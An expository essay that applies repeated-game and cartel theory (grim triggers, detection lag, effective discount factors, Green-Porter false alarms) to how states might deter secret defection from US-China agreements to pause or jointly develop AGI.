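# Imperfect monitoring and detection lag in deterring secret defection from AGI agreements

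## Secret defection from an AGI agreement as a repeated game

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Several groups of researchers have proposed that the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, agree to hold back its development or to develop it jointly. A party could sign such an agreement and comply in public while running a hidden program, meaning secret frontier AI development that breaches the agreement. Whether the other parties can deter this depends a good deal on how soon and how reliably they would detect it.

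Economists have studied this problem in cartels. Each firm in a price-fixing agreement can gain by secretly undercutting the others, and because no court will enforce the agreement, the main deterrent is the threat of a price war. That threat deters less when firms discover the undercutting late or can't distinguish it from a fall in demand. Economists can use the theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly, to quantify both effects, and much of that theory also applies to states.

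### The agreements and the temptation to cheat

The strictest proposals are for a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in computing power outside monitored facilities. Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan (2026) examines in *Agreements Have a Clock*, centers on a later and shorter pause. The two countries would reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

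Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, think that states will never accept a halt, because they would have to give up the medicine, science and wealth that advanced AI could bring. They propose merging a leading lab from each country into one, funded by both governments, with the computing power for running its models split roughly equally. They argue that a promise to share models would fail on its own, because a state could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. They would therefore keep the joint lab the best in the world, so that its members have access to the most advanced models. This works only while no member's hidden program overtakes the joint lab, and such a program could use whatever the member's own researchers learn there. A joint project therefore needs protection against secret defection almost as much as a pause does.

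A party that cheats gains a lead over rivals who have paused development. Goldstein and Salib report that some expect a large enough lead to give the winner unassailable military dominance and to expose the second-place country to possible annihilation if war breaks out. The other parties have few ways to deter cheating when the gain is that large. They could sabotage the cheater's data centers, but Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that a peace resting on threats of sabotage carries a high risk of war and is stable only if rivals can see well into each other's projects. They could also resume their own development, which requires no attack and directly shrinks the lead that made cheating attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that a cheater can easily abandon a verification-based agreement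 suddenly, but for the same reason the other side can abandon it as soon as it detects the breach.

As of late 2026, diplomacy has not produced either kind of agreement. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that their presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" in November. No verified limit on frontier AI is in force, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the methods for checking one vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

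### The game played once

In each period, two parties each choose whether to comply or race. A party gets b if it cheats undetected, c if both comply, and r if both race openly. The running example uses b = 3, c = 2 and r = 1. A party that complies while the other cheats gets 0, the worst payoff. Each entry below is the payoff to the party choosing the row.

| | The other complies | The other races |
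|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Racing gives a party 3 instead of 2 if its rival complies, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. A party that plays only once therefore does better by racing, whatever it expects its rival to do. In this prisoner's dilemma, both parties race and get 1 each, when they would have gotten 2 each if both had complied.

Gan derives the same ordering from more basic quantities. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Undetected cheating then yields (1 − 0.2) × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, compared with 2.5 for joint compliance, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for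 waiting while the rival advances. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

Some writers deny that b exceeds c. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to comply if the other does and races only out of fear. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint depends on sufficient confidence that the other side is constrained. To see how much confidence is needed, suppose cheating yields 1.5 instead of 3 in the running example. A party that puts probability π on the other's compliance expects 2π from complying and 1.5π + (1 − π) from racing, so it complies if π is at least 2/3. If joint compliance were worth 4, π would only need to be at least 2/7. *The Manhattan Trap* accordingly claims that verification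 could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible, given how bad a race would be.

Which of the two games states are in depends largely on how dangerous they think it would be to sprint alone. Gan assumes that a country advancing alone runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, cheating stops being worthwhile once that risk reaches 34 percent, a small difference given how widely estimates of the risk vary. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar dependence in a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. (They think the results might extend to the United States and China.) When the risk is low, the firms race. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from the pattern alone. When the risk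 is high, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. This section works through the case b > c because it is harder for an agreement and calls for deterrence.

### Repetition and the threat to race

Now suppose the parties face the same choice every period, with no known last period. If both were certain that their dealings would end in 2040, neither would lose anything later by cheating that year. Each would therefore expect the other to cheat then, which removes the reason to comply in 2039, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end date undermines compliance less, because the parties always have some possible future cooperation to lose.

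The discount factor, δ, is the weight a party puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, and a payoff of 1 the period after is worth 0.81. We can also express discounting as a continuous yearly rate, ρ, so that δ = e^(−ρΔ) for a period of Δ years. At a rate of 10 percent a year, δ is about 0.90 if a period lasts one year and about 0.50 if it lasts seven. The length of a period is in effect the time a cheater has before the others respond, so slower detection lowers δ and weakens deterrence.

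A trigger strategy is a rule to cooperate until a specified signal appears and then to punish, for a time or forever. In its harshest form, the grim trigger, a party complies until it sees a breach and races ever after. Suppose both parties follow it. A party that always complies gets

c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ).

A party that cheats now gets b once and then r in every later period, because the other party has started to race and the cheater's best reply is to race too:

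b + δr + δ²r + … = b + δr/(1 − δ).

Compliance is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives c ≥ (1 − δ)b + δr, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (b − c)/(b − r).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. Its numerator is the one-period gain from cheating, and its denominator is that gain plus c − r, the loss in each later period of racing. In the running example it is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.9, compliance is worth 20 and cheating 12, so the agreement holds. At δ = 0.4, compliance is worth about 3.3 and cheating about 3.7, so it fails. A bigger prize raises the critical value, which is 3/4 when b = 5. Gan's payoffs, if they recurred every period, would put it at about 0.32. If b is below c, as in a trust dilemma, any discount factor satisfies the condition.

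The parties can also punish a breach by racing for a fixed number of periods and then returning to the agreement, instead of racing forever. In the running example, this deters cheating if the discounted losses of 1 in each punishment period add up to at least the cheater's gain of 1. Two periods of racing deter a party whose δ is at least 0.62, and three periods deter a party whose δ is at least 0.54. A single period deters nobody who discounts at all. Shorter punishments do less harm if a race starts by mistake, which gives the parties a reason to want them, but they deter only patient parties.

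The threat to resume racing deters defection only if carrying it out is in the interest of the country that made it. In the table it is, because racing against a racer yields 1 and complying yields 0, so neither side gains by stopping alone. In Gan's formulation, a country that discovers a breach will restart if the strategic control it recovers, weighted by the chance of surviving the race, outweighs the added development cost and the added risk to everything else it values. In Gan's example, these come to 1.2 and 0.8 respectively. But if the catastrophe risk of a two-sided race rises from 40 to 54 percent and the other numbers stay the same, that country would do better not to restart. The fear of catastrophe that brings states to an agreement can therefore, if strong enough, remove the threat meant to protect it.

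Fudenberg and Koh show that, in their two-firm model, a grim trigger sustains permanent restraint if and only if each firm prefers permanent restraint to a permanent race, provided the disaster risk is low enough for the threat of racing to be credible. This result needs no separate condition on patience, because each firm sees the other's progress continuously and can respond at once, so a cheater has no period in which to collect b. The condition in the discrete game likewise reduces to c > r as the periods shrink to zero and δ approaches 1. Fudenberg and Koh also show that no credible punishment is harsher than the race.

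The general result behind these calculations is the folk theorem. If players are patient enough and can see what the others do, they can sustain as an equilibrium any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the running example that payoff is r = 1, which a party can always secure by racing. Full compliance gives both parties more than this, and so does a lopsided bargain in which one party may advance alone in one period out of ten, averaging 2.1 to the other's 1.8. Permanent racing remains an equilibrium too, as it does in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. The theorem shows that patient rivals can cooperate, but not whether they will or on what terms.

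### What the parties can see

The analysis so far has assumed that every party learns of a breach before it next has to choose. Game theorists call this perfect monitoring, meaning that at each move every player knows everything all players have done so far. Under imperfect monitoring, players see only signals whose likelihood depends on what the others did, such as an unexplained rise in a region's electricity use. Monitoring is public if all parties see the same signals, and private if some signals reach only one party. A joint inspectorate that reported its findings to every member would supply public signals. An intercepted message is a private signal, and the government that holds it may be unable to share it without revealing the source.

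Proposals for AI would produce both kinds. Scher and colleagues combine mandatory reporting and challenge inspections with whistleblowers and national intelligence, and they support independent checking by the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for placing inspectors from both countries inside frontier labs, with read-only access to logs, code and internal messages. The inspectors' findings would be public in the technical sense only if they were reported to both governments.

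Real monitoring suffers from both delay and noise. A delayed signal is accurate but late, so the cheater collects b for longer before the race begins. Fudenberg and Koh study delay by itself in an extension of their model, where each firm sees exactly what its rival's capability was a fixed time ago. A noisy signal arrives promptly but may indicate a breach when everyone has complied, or miss a hidden program. Delay does no harm as long as all the parties comply, but noise can, because a party that responds to every bad signal will eventually start a race even though no one has cheated.

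Like the grim trigger, the standard models of both faults rest on the assumption that the other parties will be willing and able to punish cheating whenever they discover it. This is usually a safe assumption for a cartel, since a price war hurts the cheater whenever it starts. But a hidden AI program might reach breakout, the point at which the others can no longer undo its advantage, before they discover it, and a threat to race would then come too late. In a model without breakout, discovery always comes in time to reduce the cheater's payoff from b to r.

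## How detection delay lowers the effective discount factor

To isolate the effect of delay, suppose the other parties never raise a false alarm and always find a hidden program before breakout. The cheater's gain then depends on how long it collects b.

### From breach to response

That time is the response lag, during which the other parties have to detect the program, confirm that it breaches the agreement, decide what to do, and act. Acting may be slow, because a country that has paused has to reassemble its research teams and train new models before its racing reduces the cheater's gain. If detection takes 18 months, confirmation 4, the decision 2 and the restart 6, the cheater collects b for 30 months.

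Only the total delay matters to the cheater, so shortening the restart by a month deters cheating as much as detecting it a month sooner. Parties could therefore strengthen an agreement by keeping idle chips and staff ready, though a cheater could use those reserves in a hidden program.

Cartel members, too, can notice a breach before they are able to respond to it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, points out that firms that set their prices for long periods cannot retaliate promptly, however quickly they notice a price cut. The US government has exploited this kind of delay by buying vaccines in bulk. When auctions are fewer and larger, a bidder that undercuts the others wins more business and faces retaliation later.

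Some members of an agreement may also learn of a breach later than others. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder 2009) analyzes a prisoner's dilemma with three players. Each gets 3 per period if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector gets 4, and a player who defects alongside one other gets 2. If everyone sees all moves immediately, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/3. If two of the players see each other's moves one period late, while the third sees both immediately, the requirement rises to 0.414. It never exceeds 1/2, however long the delay, because the third player starts to defect as soon as it sees the breach, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 4 to 2. One well-informed member can therefore provide much of the deterrence, provided that its own retaliation hurts the cheater. When punishing is costly to the punishers, players in Kinateder's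 model keep to the agreement until every member knows of the breach, so the slowest channel determines how long punishment is delayed.

### The longest tolerable lag

Suppose the others respond L periods after the breach. The cheater gets b in each of the first L periods and r in every later one, for a total of

b(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) + r(δ^L + δ^(L+1) + …) = [(1 − δ^L)b + δ^L r]/(1 − δ).

Complying is still worth c/(1 − δ), so the agreement holds if

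c ≥ (1 − δ^L)b + δ^L r, or δ^L ≥ (b − c)/(b − r).

This is the condition for the grim trigger with δ^L in place of δ. Ivaldi and colleagues make the same substitution for two identical firms that can respond only every T periods, which raises the critical discount factor from 1/2 to (1/2)^(1/T). The quantity on the left, written δₑ below, is the effective discount factor, the weight that a would-be cheater puts on a punishment that arrives late.

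In continuous time, with L in years, δₑ = e^(−ρL). Taking logarithms gives the longest lag at which the agreement still holds:

L ≤ ln[(b − r)/(b − c)]/ρ.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives this condition for two states that cannot detect or respond to a defection for a fixed time. In the running example, with b = 3, c = 2 and r = 1, the right-hand side is ln 2/ρ, which is 6.9 years at a discount rate of 10 percent a year and 13.9 years at 5 percent.

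If parties discount the future at ordinary rates, a detection lag of a few months barely weakens deterrence. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a punishment that comes six months late keeps 95 percent of its weight. A party that cheats and is punished after six months gets a total payoff of about 11, compared with 20 for complying. Cutting the lag to one month would raise the weight to 99 percent, which could make a difference only if the agreement was already close to deterring defection.

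The tolerable lag depends heavily on the temptation payoff b. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it falls to 2.9 years if b is 5, about one year if b is 11, and about five weeks if b is 101. For large b, the tolerable lag is roughly (c − r)/(b − c) divided by ρ, so doubling the gain from cheating, b − c, halves it. For governments that expect a lead in AI to bring lasting military dominance, b might well be in the upper part of this range.

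The tolerable lag also depends on how the parties divide the benefits. Suppose complying is worth 2.2 a year to one party and 1.8 to the other, with b and r unchanged. At a 10 percent discount rate, the favored party would tolerate a lag of 9.2 years but the other only 5.1. Since both must comply, the agreement can withstand a lag of only 5.1 years. Fearon shows that for two equally powerful states an even split is the easiest to enforce. In Fearon's model, two states must first settle on one of two deals, and the more they value the future, the longer each holds out for the deal it prefers. The states that could best tolerate slow detection may therefore also take the longest to sign.

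### When the relationship may end for other reasons

A cheater also discounts a punishment that may never come. A war over something else or a change of government could end the agreement before the others respond. Let λ be the yearly rate at which such events occur. The chance that the relationship survives for L years is e^(−λL), and multiplying this by the ordinary discount gives

δₑ = e^(−(ρ + λ)L).

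The longest tolerable lag becomes ln[(b − r)/(b − c)]/(ρ + λ). With ρ = 0.05 and λ = 1, it is 0.66 years, or about 8 months, compared with 13.9 years when impatience is the only source of discounting (λ = 0). A λ of 1 is pessimistic, since it means the relationship lasts one more year on average and has a 37 percent chance of surviving a full year. With λ = 0.2, the relationship lasts five more years on average and the longest tolerable lag is 2.8 years.

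The table shows the weight a would-be cheater puts on punishment under three assumptions. In the running example, the agreement holds when this weight is at least 0.5.

| Response lag | ρ = 0.10, λ = 0 | ρ = 0.05, λ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.05, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 6 months | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 1 year | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 2 years | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 5 years | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

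Finding a hidden program in three months rather than a year hardly matters when both sides expect the agreement to last, but it determines whether anyone complies when both expect it to collapse soon. Doubt about the agreement can therefore reinforce itself, since a government that doubts it will last has more reason to cheat, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to doubt it too.

The calculation assumes that a cheater gains nothing extra if the relationship ends while its program is still hidden. This overstates deterrence, because a head start is most useful when open racing resumes. If the head start brings a one-time gain of W, the payoff from cheating rises by λW a year, from b to b + λW. In the running example with ρ = 0.05, λ = 1 and W = 1, the critical value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the tolerable lag falls from 8 months to under 5.

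Outsiders can do similar damage without ending the agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a two-firm cartel in which a newcomer may enter each period and compete away the profits. If the probability of entry is one half, the critical discount factor rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because the members have less future profit to lose. A country or company outside an AI agreement could have the same effect if it caught up with the members.

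Growing stakes raise the effective discount factor. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when a market grows at rate g, firms behave as if their discount factor were (1 + g)δ. If b, c and r all grew by 5 percent a year as AI became more valuable, the growth would offset 5 percentage points of annual discounting. At ρ = 0.10 and λ = 0, this would double the tolerable lag to 13.9 years.

### Unpredictable detection

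Nobody can promise to find a hidden program after exactly two years. If the response comes after a random time τ, the cheater gets b until τ and r afterwards, and the earlier derivation goes through with the expected value of e^(−ρτ) as the effective discount factor. Suppose the others detect the program at a constant rate μ, so that each month of hiding is as risky as the last, and respond at once. Averaging over all possible detection times gives

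δₑ = ∫ μe^(−μt) e^(−ρt) dt = μ/(ρ + μ),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Adding outside termination gives μ/(ρ + λ + μ). If the parties did not discount at all, this would simply be the probability that detection comes before the relationship ends. A fixed time R for confirming, deciding and acting multiplies the result by e^(−(ρ + λ)R). With ρ = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, an average of one year to detect a program and one more year to respond give 0.80 × 0.78, or about 0.62.

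For the same average lag, an unpredictable response deters better than one on a fixed schedule. Compare a response that always comes after 7 years with one that is equally likely to come after 2 or 12. At ρ = 0.10, the fixed lag gives a weight of 0.497, just short of the 0.5 required in the running example. The random lag gives (0.819 + 0.301)/2 = 0.56, which is enough. A response five years early hurts the cheater more than a response five years late helps it, because discounting gives the later years less weight. This follows from the convexity of e^(−ρτ) in τ, which makes its average over random lags higher than its value at the average lag.

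With a constant detection rate, the longest tolerable average lag is (c − r)/(b − c) divided by ρ + λ. In the running example, this is 10 years at ρ = 0.10, compared with 6.9 years for a fixed lag. With ρ = 0.05 and λ = 1, it is 11.4 months instead of 7.9. The difference between random and fixed lags is negligible when the lag is short relative to the parties' patience. At ρ = 0.10, an average lag of one year gives an effective discount factor of 0.909 if detection is random and 0.905 if it is fixed. The comparison also assumes that the program cannot win during one of the long lags.

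Inspectors get this benefit only if their targets cannot predict the timing. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied US nursing homes, where inspections are typically unannounced but often predictable. The homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and patient survival follows the same pattern. An AI developer could do the same if inspectors saw only what was running on the day they came. Scheduled visits would never find a program that shut down before each one and left no trace, so they would put no limit on the detection lag.

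People also may not weigh uncertain dates the way the formula requires. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2014), in *Time Lotteries*, show that anyone who maximizes expected discounted payoffs must prefer a prize on a random date to the same prize on a fixed date equal to the random date's average. They offered 197 people real choices, such as $15 in two weeks against $15 in either one week (with a 75 percent chance) or five. On the first question, 66 percent took the fixed date in the version with longer delays and 56 percent in the version with shorter ones. Fewer than one in ten consistently chose the way the standard model predicts.

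The result does not carry over directly, because the experiment involved prizes and a would-be cheater faces punishment. The subjects who most disliked risk in ordinary money gambles also tended to prefer a known date. If governments are averse to risk in their total payoff, an unpredictably timed response should deter them more than the formula implies. A cheater already loses more from early discovery than it gains from late discovery, and risk aversion gives that loss more weight.

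### How much restraint survives

In the running example the parties either comply fully or race, so a small increase in the lag can destroy the whole agreement. Real agreements can be more or less strict. Let x measure the depth of restraint, from 0 for an open race to 1 for a complete halt, and suppose that restraint of depth x is worth x a year to each party, compared with racing. Suppose also that a party that cheats gains a further 2x² a year until the others respond. The square reflects an assumption that cheating gives little advantage over rivals who are developing almost freely and a large one over rivals who have stopped.

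Complying is worthwhile if x ≥ (1 − δₑ)(x + 2x²), since cheating yields x + 2x² before the response and nothing after it. Dividing by x and rearranging gives the deepest restraint that the parties can sustain:

x = δₑ/(2(1 − δₑ)), or 1 if this is larger.

The table shows the result for three effective discount factors, with the fixed response lags that would produce them.

| Effective discount factor | Lag at ρ = 0.10, λ = 0 | Lag at ρ = 0.05, λ = 1 | Deepest sustainable x |
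|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4.1 years | 4.6 months | 1 |
| 1/2 | 6.9 years | 7.9 months | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 13.9 years | 15.8 months | 1/6 |

Delay up to the first of these lags does not reduce what the parties can sustain. Beyond it they have to settle for a lower x, but some agreement is always possible, because the temptation shrinks faster than the benefit as x falls. If the temptation were proportional to x, x would drop out of the condition and the parties could sustain either everything or nothing. Ivaldi and colleagues find this all-or-nothing pattern in their simplest cartel, where two firms sell identical goods and have the same costs, but they call it specific to that example. More generally, within a range of discount factors, more patient firms can sustain higher prices.

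Negotiators who expect slow detection can therefore ask for less instead of giving up. For instance, they might cap the largest training runs at a level that still permits progress and postpone a near-total halt until monitoring improves. By the same reasoning, a good record of compliance with a shallow agreement is weak evidence that a deeper one would hold. Fearon describes a related selection effect. States have no reason to bargain seriously over terms they expect to be unenforceable, so negotiations take place mostly where monitoring and enforcement look manageable.

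### Delay and the folk theorem

Kinateder proves that the folk theorem still holds when every player sees every other player's moves accurately after a fixed, known delay, which may differ between pairs of players.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the result to lags that vary randomly up to some maximum. Suppose that periods last a year and that news arrives at most two years late. The players treat years 1, 4, 7 and so on as one game, years 2, 5, 8 and so on as a second, and years 3, 6, 9 and so on as a third. By year 4, everyone has seen what happened in year 1, so there is no observation delay within each game. But the moves in each game are three years apart, so its discount factor is δ³. An agreement that needed a δ of 1/2 without delay now needs one of about 0.79, the cube root of 1/2.

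If lags have no maximum, or if some news never arrives, no spacing can guarantee that everyone has seen the relevant signal, so a party that learns of a breach can't be sure that the others know. Fudenberg and colleagues still obtain folk theorems for two players whose signals are almost perfect when they arrive, and for players who can send each other messages every period.

These theorems concern players whose patience is nearly unlimited, for whom any finite lag is a negligible part of the future, so they do not determine what a government with a given discount rate can sustain. Kinateder shows that delay can shrink the set of sustainable patterns for intermediate discount factors. In the three-player example, the one-period delay rules out full cooperation for discount factors between 1/3 and 0.414. The theorem also does not identify the best strategy for a given delay. When signals are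 noisy as well as late, it is unsettled whether delay helps or hurts cooperation. In theory it can help, but Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, found that it hurt in the laboratory.

The repeated game also stays the same each period, whereas the technology governed by an AI agreement keeps changing. In *Games with Delays*, Berwanger and van den Bogaard (2015) study games that move between states as the players act. They show that equilibrium outcomes can survive bounded, unpredictable delays when players care about measures such as their long-run average payoff, which no finite stretch of cheating can affect. Guarantees are hard to give with discounting, they add, because the game may take arbitrarily long to return to the state in which a breach occurred. An AI race may never return to that state, since a hidden program keeps the capabilities it has gained after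 others discover it. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about innovative markets, where one firm's drastic innovation reduces both the value of future collusion and the harm its rivals can do in retaliation.

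## Noisy signals and false alarms in cartel models

Signals that arrive promptly can still be wrong. A cartel member whose sales fall can't be sure that a rival has undercut it. It has to decide how far its sales must fall before it starts a price war, and any threshold it picks will sometimes start one by mistake.

### How Stigler's cartel members infer cheating

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats policing a cartel as an information problem. The members agree on a price, but each negotiates privately with its customers and can secretly offer them a discount. Some cartels have inspected their members' accounts, which Stigler thought gave only limited assurance. Customers know what they paid, but they learn to keep quiet if sellers withdraw every discount that comes to light. They also invent offers to test the other sellers.

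Discounts to many small customers are hard to hide. If rivals have a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, they have a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one of 100 discounts, and are almost certain to hear about at least one of 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cheating to concentrate on large customers. The same arithmetic would apply to a hidden AI program with many staff and suppliers, if each had a small, independent chance of revealing it.

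With large customers, the main evidence of cheating is that a firm wins business it would not otherwise have had. Some customers change sellers every period for ordinary reasons, so a firm can estimate how many it should lose and how many of those should go to each rival. In Stigler's test, a firm infers cheating if its losses exceed the expected number by more than one standard deviation (the typical size of random variation) and one rival gains more of the lost customers than expected, also by more than one standard deviation. Stigler put the chance of both happening by luck at about 10 percent. A stricter test would accuse fewer innocent rivals but let a cheater take more customers before anyone reacted.

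Suppose that 10 firms share 100 customers, and each customer has a 90 percent chance of staying with its usual seller. A cheater can then raise its sales by 5.4 percent at one rival's expense without failing the test, or by about 50 percent if it takes customers from all nine. With 400 customers, the gain from each rival falls to 2.4 percent because random switching averages out over larger numbers. With 100 customers but only a 70 percent chance of staying, the gain from each rival rises to 8.2 percent. New customers also make cheating harder to detect, since they have no usual seller to leave. By winning more than its share of them, a cheater can safely add 5.9 percent to its sales if new customers each period equal 1 percent of existing customers, and 17.2 percent if they equal 10 percent.

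Firms can detect more cheating by pooling their records. If the nine honest firms in the example did so, the cheater's safe gain would fall from about 50 percent to about 29 percent. However, Stigler warned that one member of the pool may be the cheater. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if its monitors relied on data the parties reported about themselves.

Firms can also wait for more evidence, but this delays detection. *Introduction to Stiglers Theory of Oligopoly* (2016) gives the example of a seller that expects 10 sales a week. Even when nobody has cheated, its sales fall below 10 in half of all weeks, and below 8 in about half of those. The seller has to average over many weeks to tell bad luck from cheating, and the more its sales normally vary, the longer that takes.

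Stigler's evidence for the theory was modest. Among eight steel products sold in 1939, average discounts from the list price ranged from 0.9 to 8.8 percent, and they were larger for products whose prices varied more from one sale to the next. Stigler took this to mean that poor information encourages price-cutting. But secret discounts make prices vary, so larger discounts and more variable prices would tend to go together even if poor information had no effect.

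Stigler recognized that a cartel with weak enforcement has to keep its price close to the competitive level, much as slow detection forces the parties to an AI agreement to accept looser limits. His theory covers punishment in less detail. He assumed that rivals would match a discount once they detected it, and did not work out how firms should respond to a suspicion that might be false.

### Green and Porter's price wars

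Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel in which each firm secretly chooses how much to produce. The market price depends on total output and random demand, so a low price could mean that a firm overproduced or that demand was weak. Firms see the price but not each other's output, so the price is a public signal of hidden actions.

The firms settle on a restricted output for each member, a trigger price, and a length T for price wars. While the market price stays at or above the trigger, each firm keeps to its restricted output. Once the price falls below the trigger, they all spend T periods producing as much as they would without an agreement, then return to the restricted output.

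A firm that overproduces earns more today. It also pushes the price down, which makes a war more likely without making it certain. Cheating does not pay if

gain from cheating ≤ δ × (increase in the probability of a war) × (loss from a war).

The loss is the difference between the value of continued cooperation and the value of a future that begins with T periods of war.

The condition has to hold for small violations as well as large ones. Ellison (2022), in a lecture at MIT, points out that a slight violation raises both profit and the chance of a price war only slightly, so a firm that cheats a little will often get away with it. A well-designed cartel therefore sets its price somewhat below the monopoly price. Near the monopoly price, a small reduction costs the members almost no profit but makes cheating less tempting.

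A higher trigger price makes a price war more likely when a firm cheats, but it also causes more wars when demand is weak. Longer wars deter cheating more but lose the firms more profit each time, so the best length is the shortest one that deters cheating. Wars of fixed length are simple to analyze but are not, in general, the best punishment. If demand is very noisy, overproduction barely changes the chance that the price will fall below any given trigger, and the firms may be unable to collude at all.

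Ellison explains the logic with a simpler model from Jean Tirole's textbook. Two firms sell to a customer that in each period orders nothing with probability α. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether the customer stayed away or the rival undercut it. Suppose both firms planned to charge the monopoly price forever, even after a million periods without a sale. Either firm could then undercut the other in every period and take the whole market without penalty, so the plan isn't an equilibrium, however patient the firms are.

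The firms can still collude for part of the time. If they fight for T periods whenever one of them sells nothing, neither gains by cheating as long as

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.98, price wars of two periods are enough to deter cheating. They can be this short because an undercut firm always sells nothing, so cheating always starts a war. In Green and Porter's own model, cheating only makes a war more likely, and each war generally has to do more damage to deter it.

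### Punishment without guilt

If the threat of a price war works, no firm in Green and Porter's model ever cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. Because the firms know that cheating does not pay under the rules, they can infer that everyone complied even when the price drops below the trigger.

Cartel members have to start a price war after a low price even when nobody cheated. If they overlooked one low price because no member had caused it, each would expect the same leniency next time. Cheating would then carry no penalty, and the agreement would collapse. With perfect monitoring, members never have to carry out a threat that succeeds in deterring cheating.

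In Green and Porter's account, a cartel with noisy information needs occasional price wars, because members would cheat if a low price had no consequences. A price war is therefore not necessarily a sign that a cartel is failing. Ellison notes that earlier scholars saw the repeated price wars among 19th-century railroads as repeated failures to collude.

A government that relies on ambiguous signals to deter hidden AI programs must therefore be prepared to respond to some alarms that it believes are false, even when the other side truthfully denies cheating.

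### False alarms in an AI agreement

Suppose an inspectorate gives both parties a reading every quarter, based on evidence such as unexplained electricity use. The false-alarm rate, p, is the probability of a bad reading when both parties comply. The detection rate, q, is the probability of a bad reading when one of them runs a hidden program. For illustration, let p = 0.02, q = 0.10 and δ = 0.98 per quarter, which discounts the future by about 8 percent a year. The payoffs are those of the running example, b = 3, c = 2 and r = 1, now per quarter.

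The parties agree to race for T quarters after any bad reading and then return to compliance. Let V be the total value of the agreement to each party at the start of a complying quarter, over and above what it would get from racing forever. A quarter of compliance adds c − r to this value and a quarter of racing adds nothing, so

V = (c − r) + δ[(1 − p)V + pδ^T V].

The first term inside the brackets covers a quarter that ends without an alarm. The second covers an alarm, after which the parties have to wait T quarters to get V again. Writing K for δ(1 − δ^T), the fraction of V that an alarm destroys, and solving for V gives

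V = (c − r)/(1 − δ + pK).

A party that cheats for one quarter gains b − c and raises the probability of an alarm from p to q. This does not pay if

(q − p)KV ≥ b − c.

Substituting for V and rearranging gives

K ≥ (1 − δ)(b − c)/[(q − p)(c − r) − p(b − c)].

The right-hand side is 0.02/(0.08 − 0.02), or one third. So 0.98(1 − 0.98^T) must be at least one third, which requires a T of at least 20.6. Each alarm must therefore trigger 21 quarters of racing, more than five years. If the parties could see every breach, two quarters of racing would be enough.

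A false alarm comes on average every 50 quarters of compliance, since 1/0.02 = 50. Over a long period, two parties that never cheat would therefore spend 21 of every 71 quarters, or about 30 percent of the time, racing each other. From the start of the agreement, each can expect a total payoff of 87.3, compared with 100 if there were no false alarms and 50 if they raced forever. False alarms therefore remove about a quarter of what the agreement gains over racing. A party that cheated in every quarter when it was supposed to comply would get 87.1, so the threat of a race is only just enough to deter cheating.

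The result is sensitive to the quality of the signal:

| False-alarm rate p | Detection rate q | Racing after each alarm | Average compliance before a false alarm | Long-run share of time spent racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 21 quarters | 50 quarters | 30% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 15 quarters | 100 quarters | 13% |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 7 quarters | 50 quarters | 12% |
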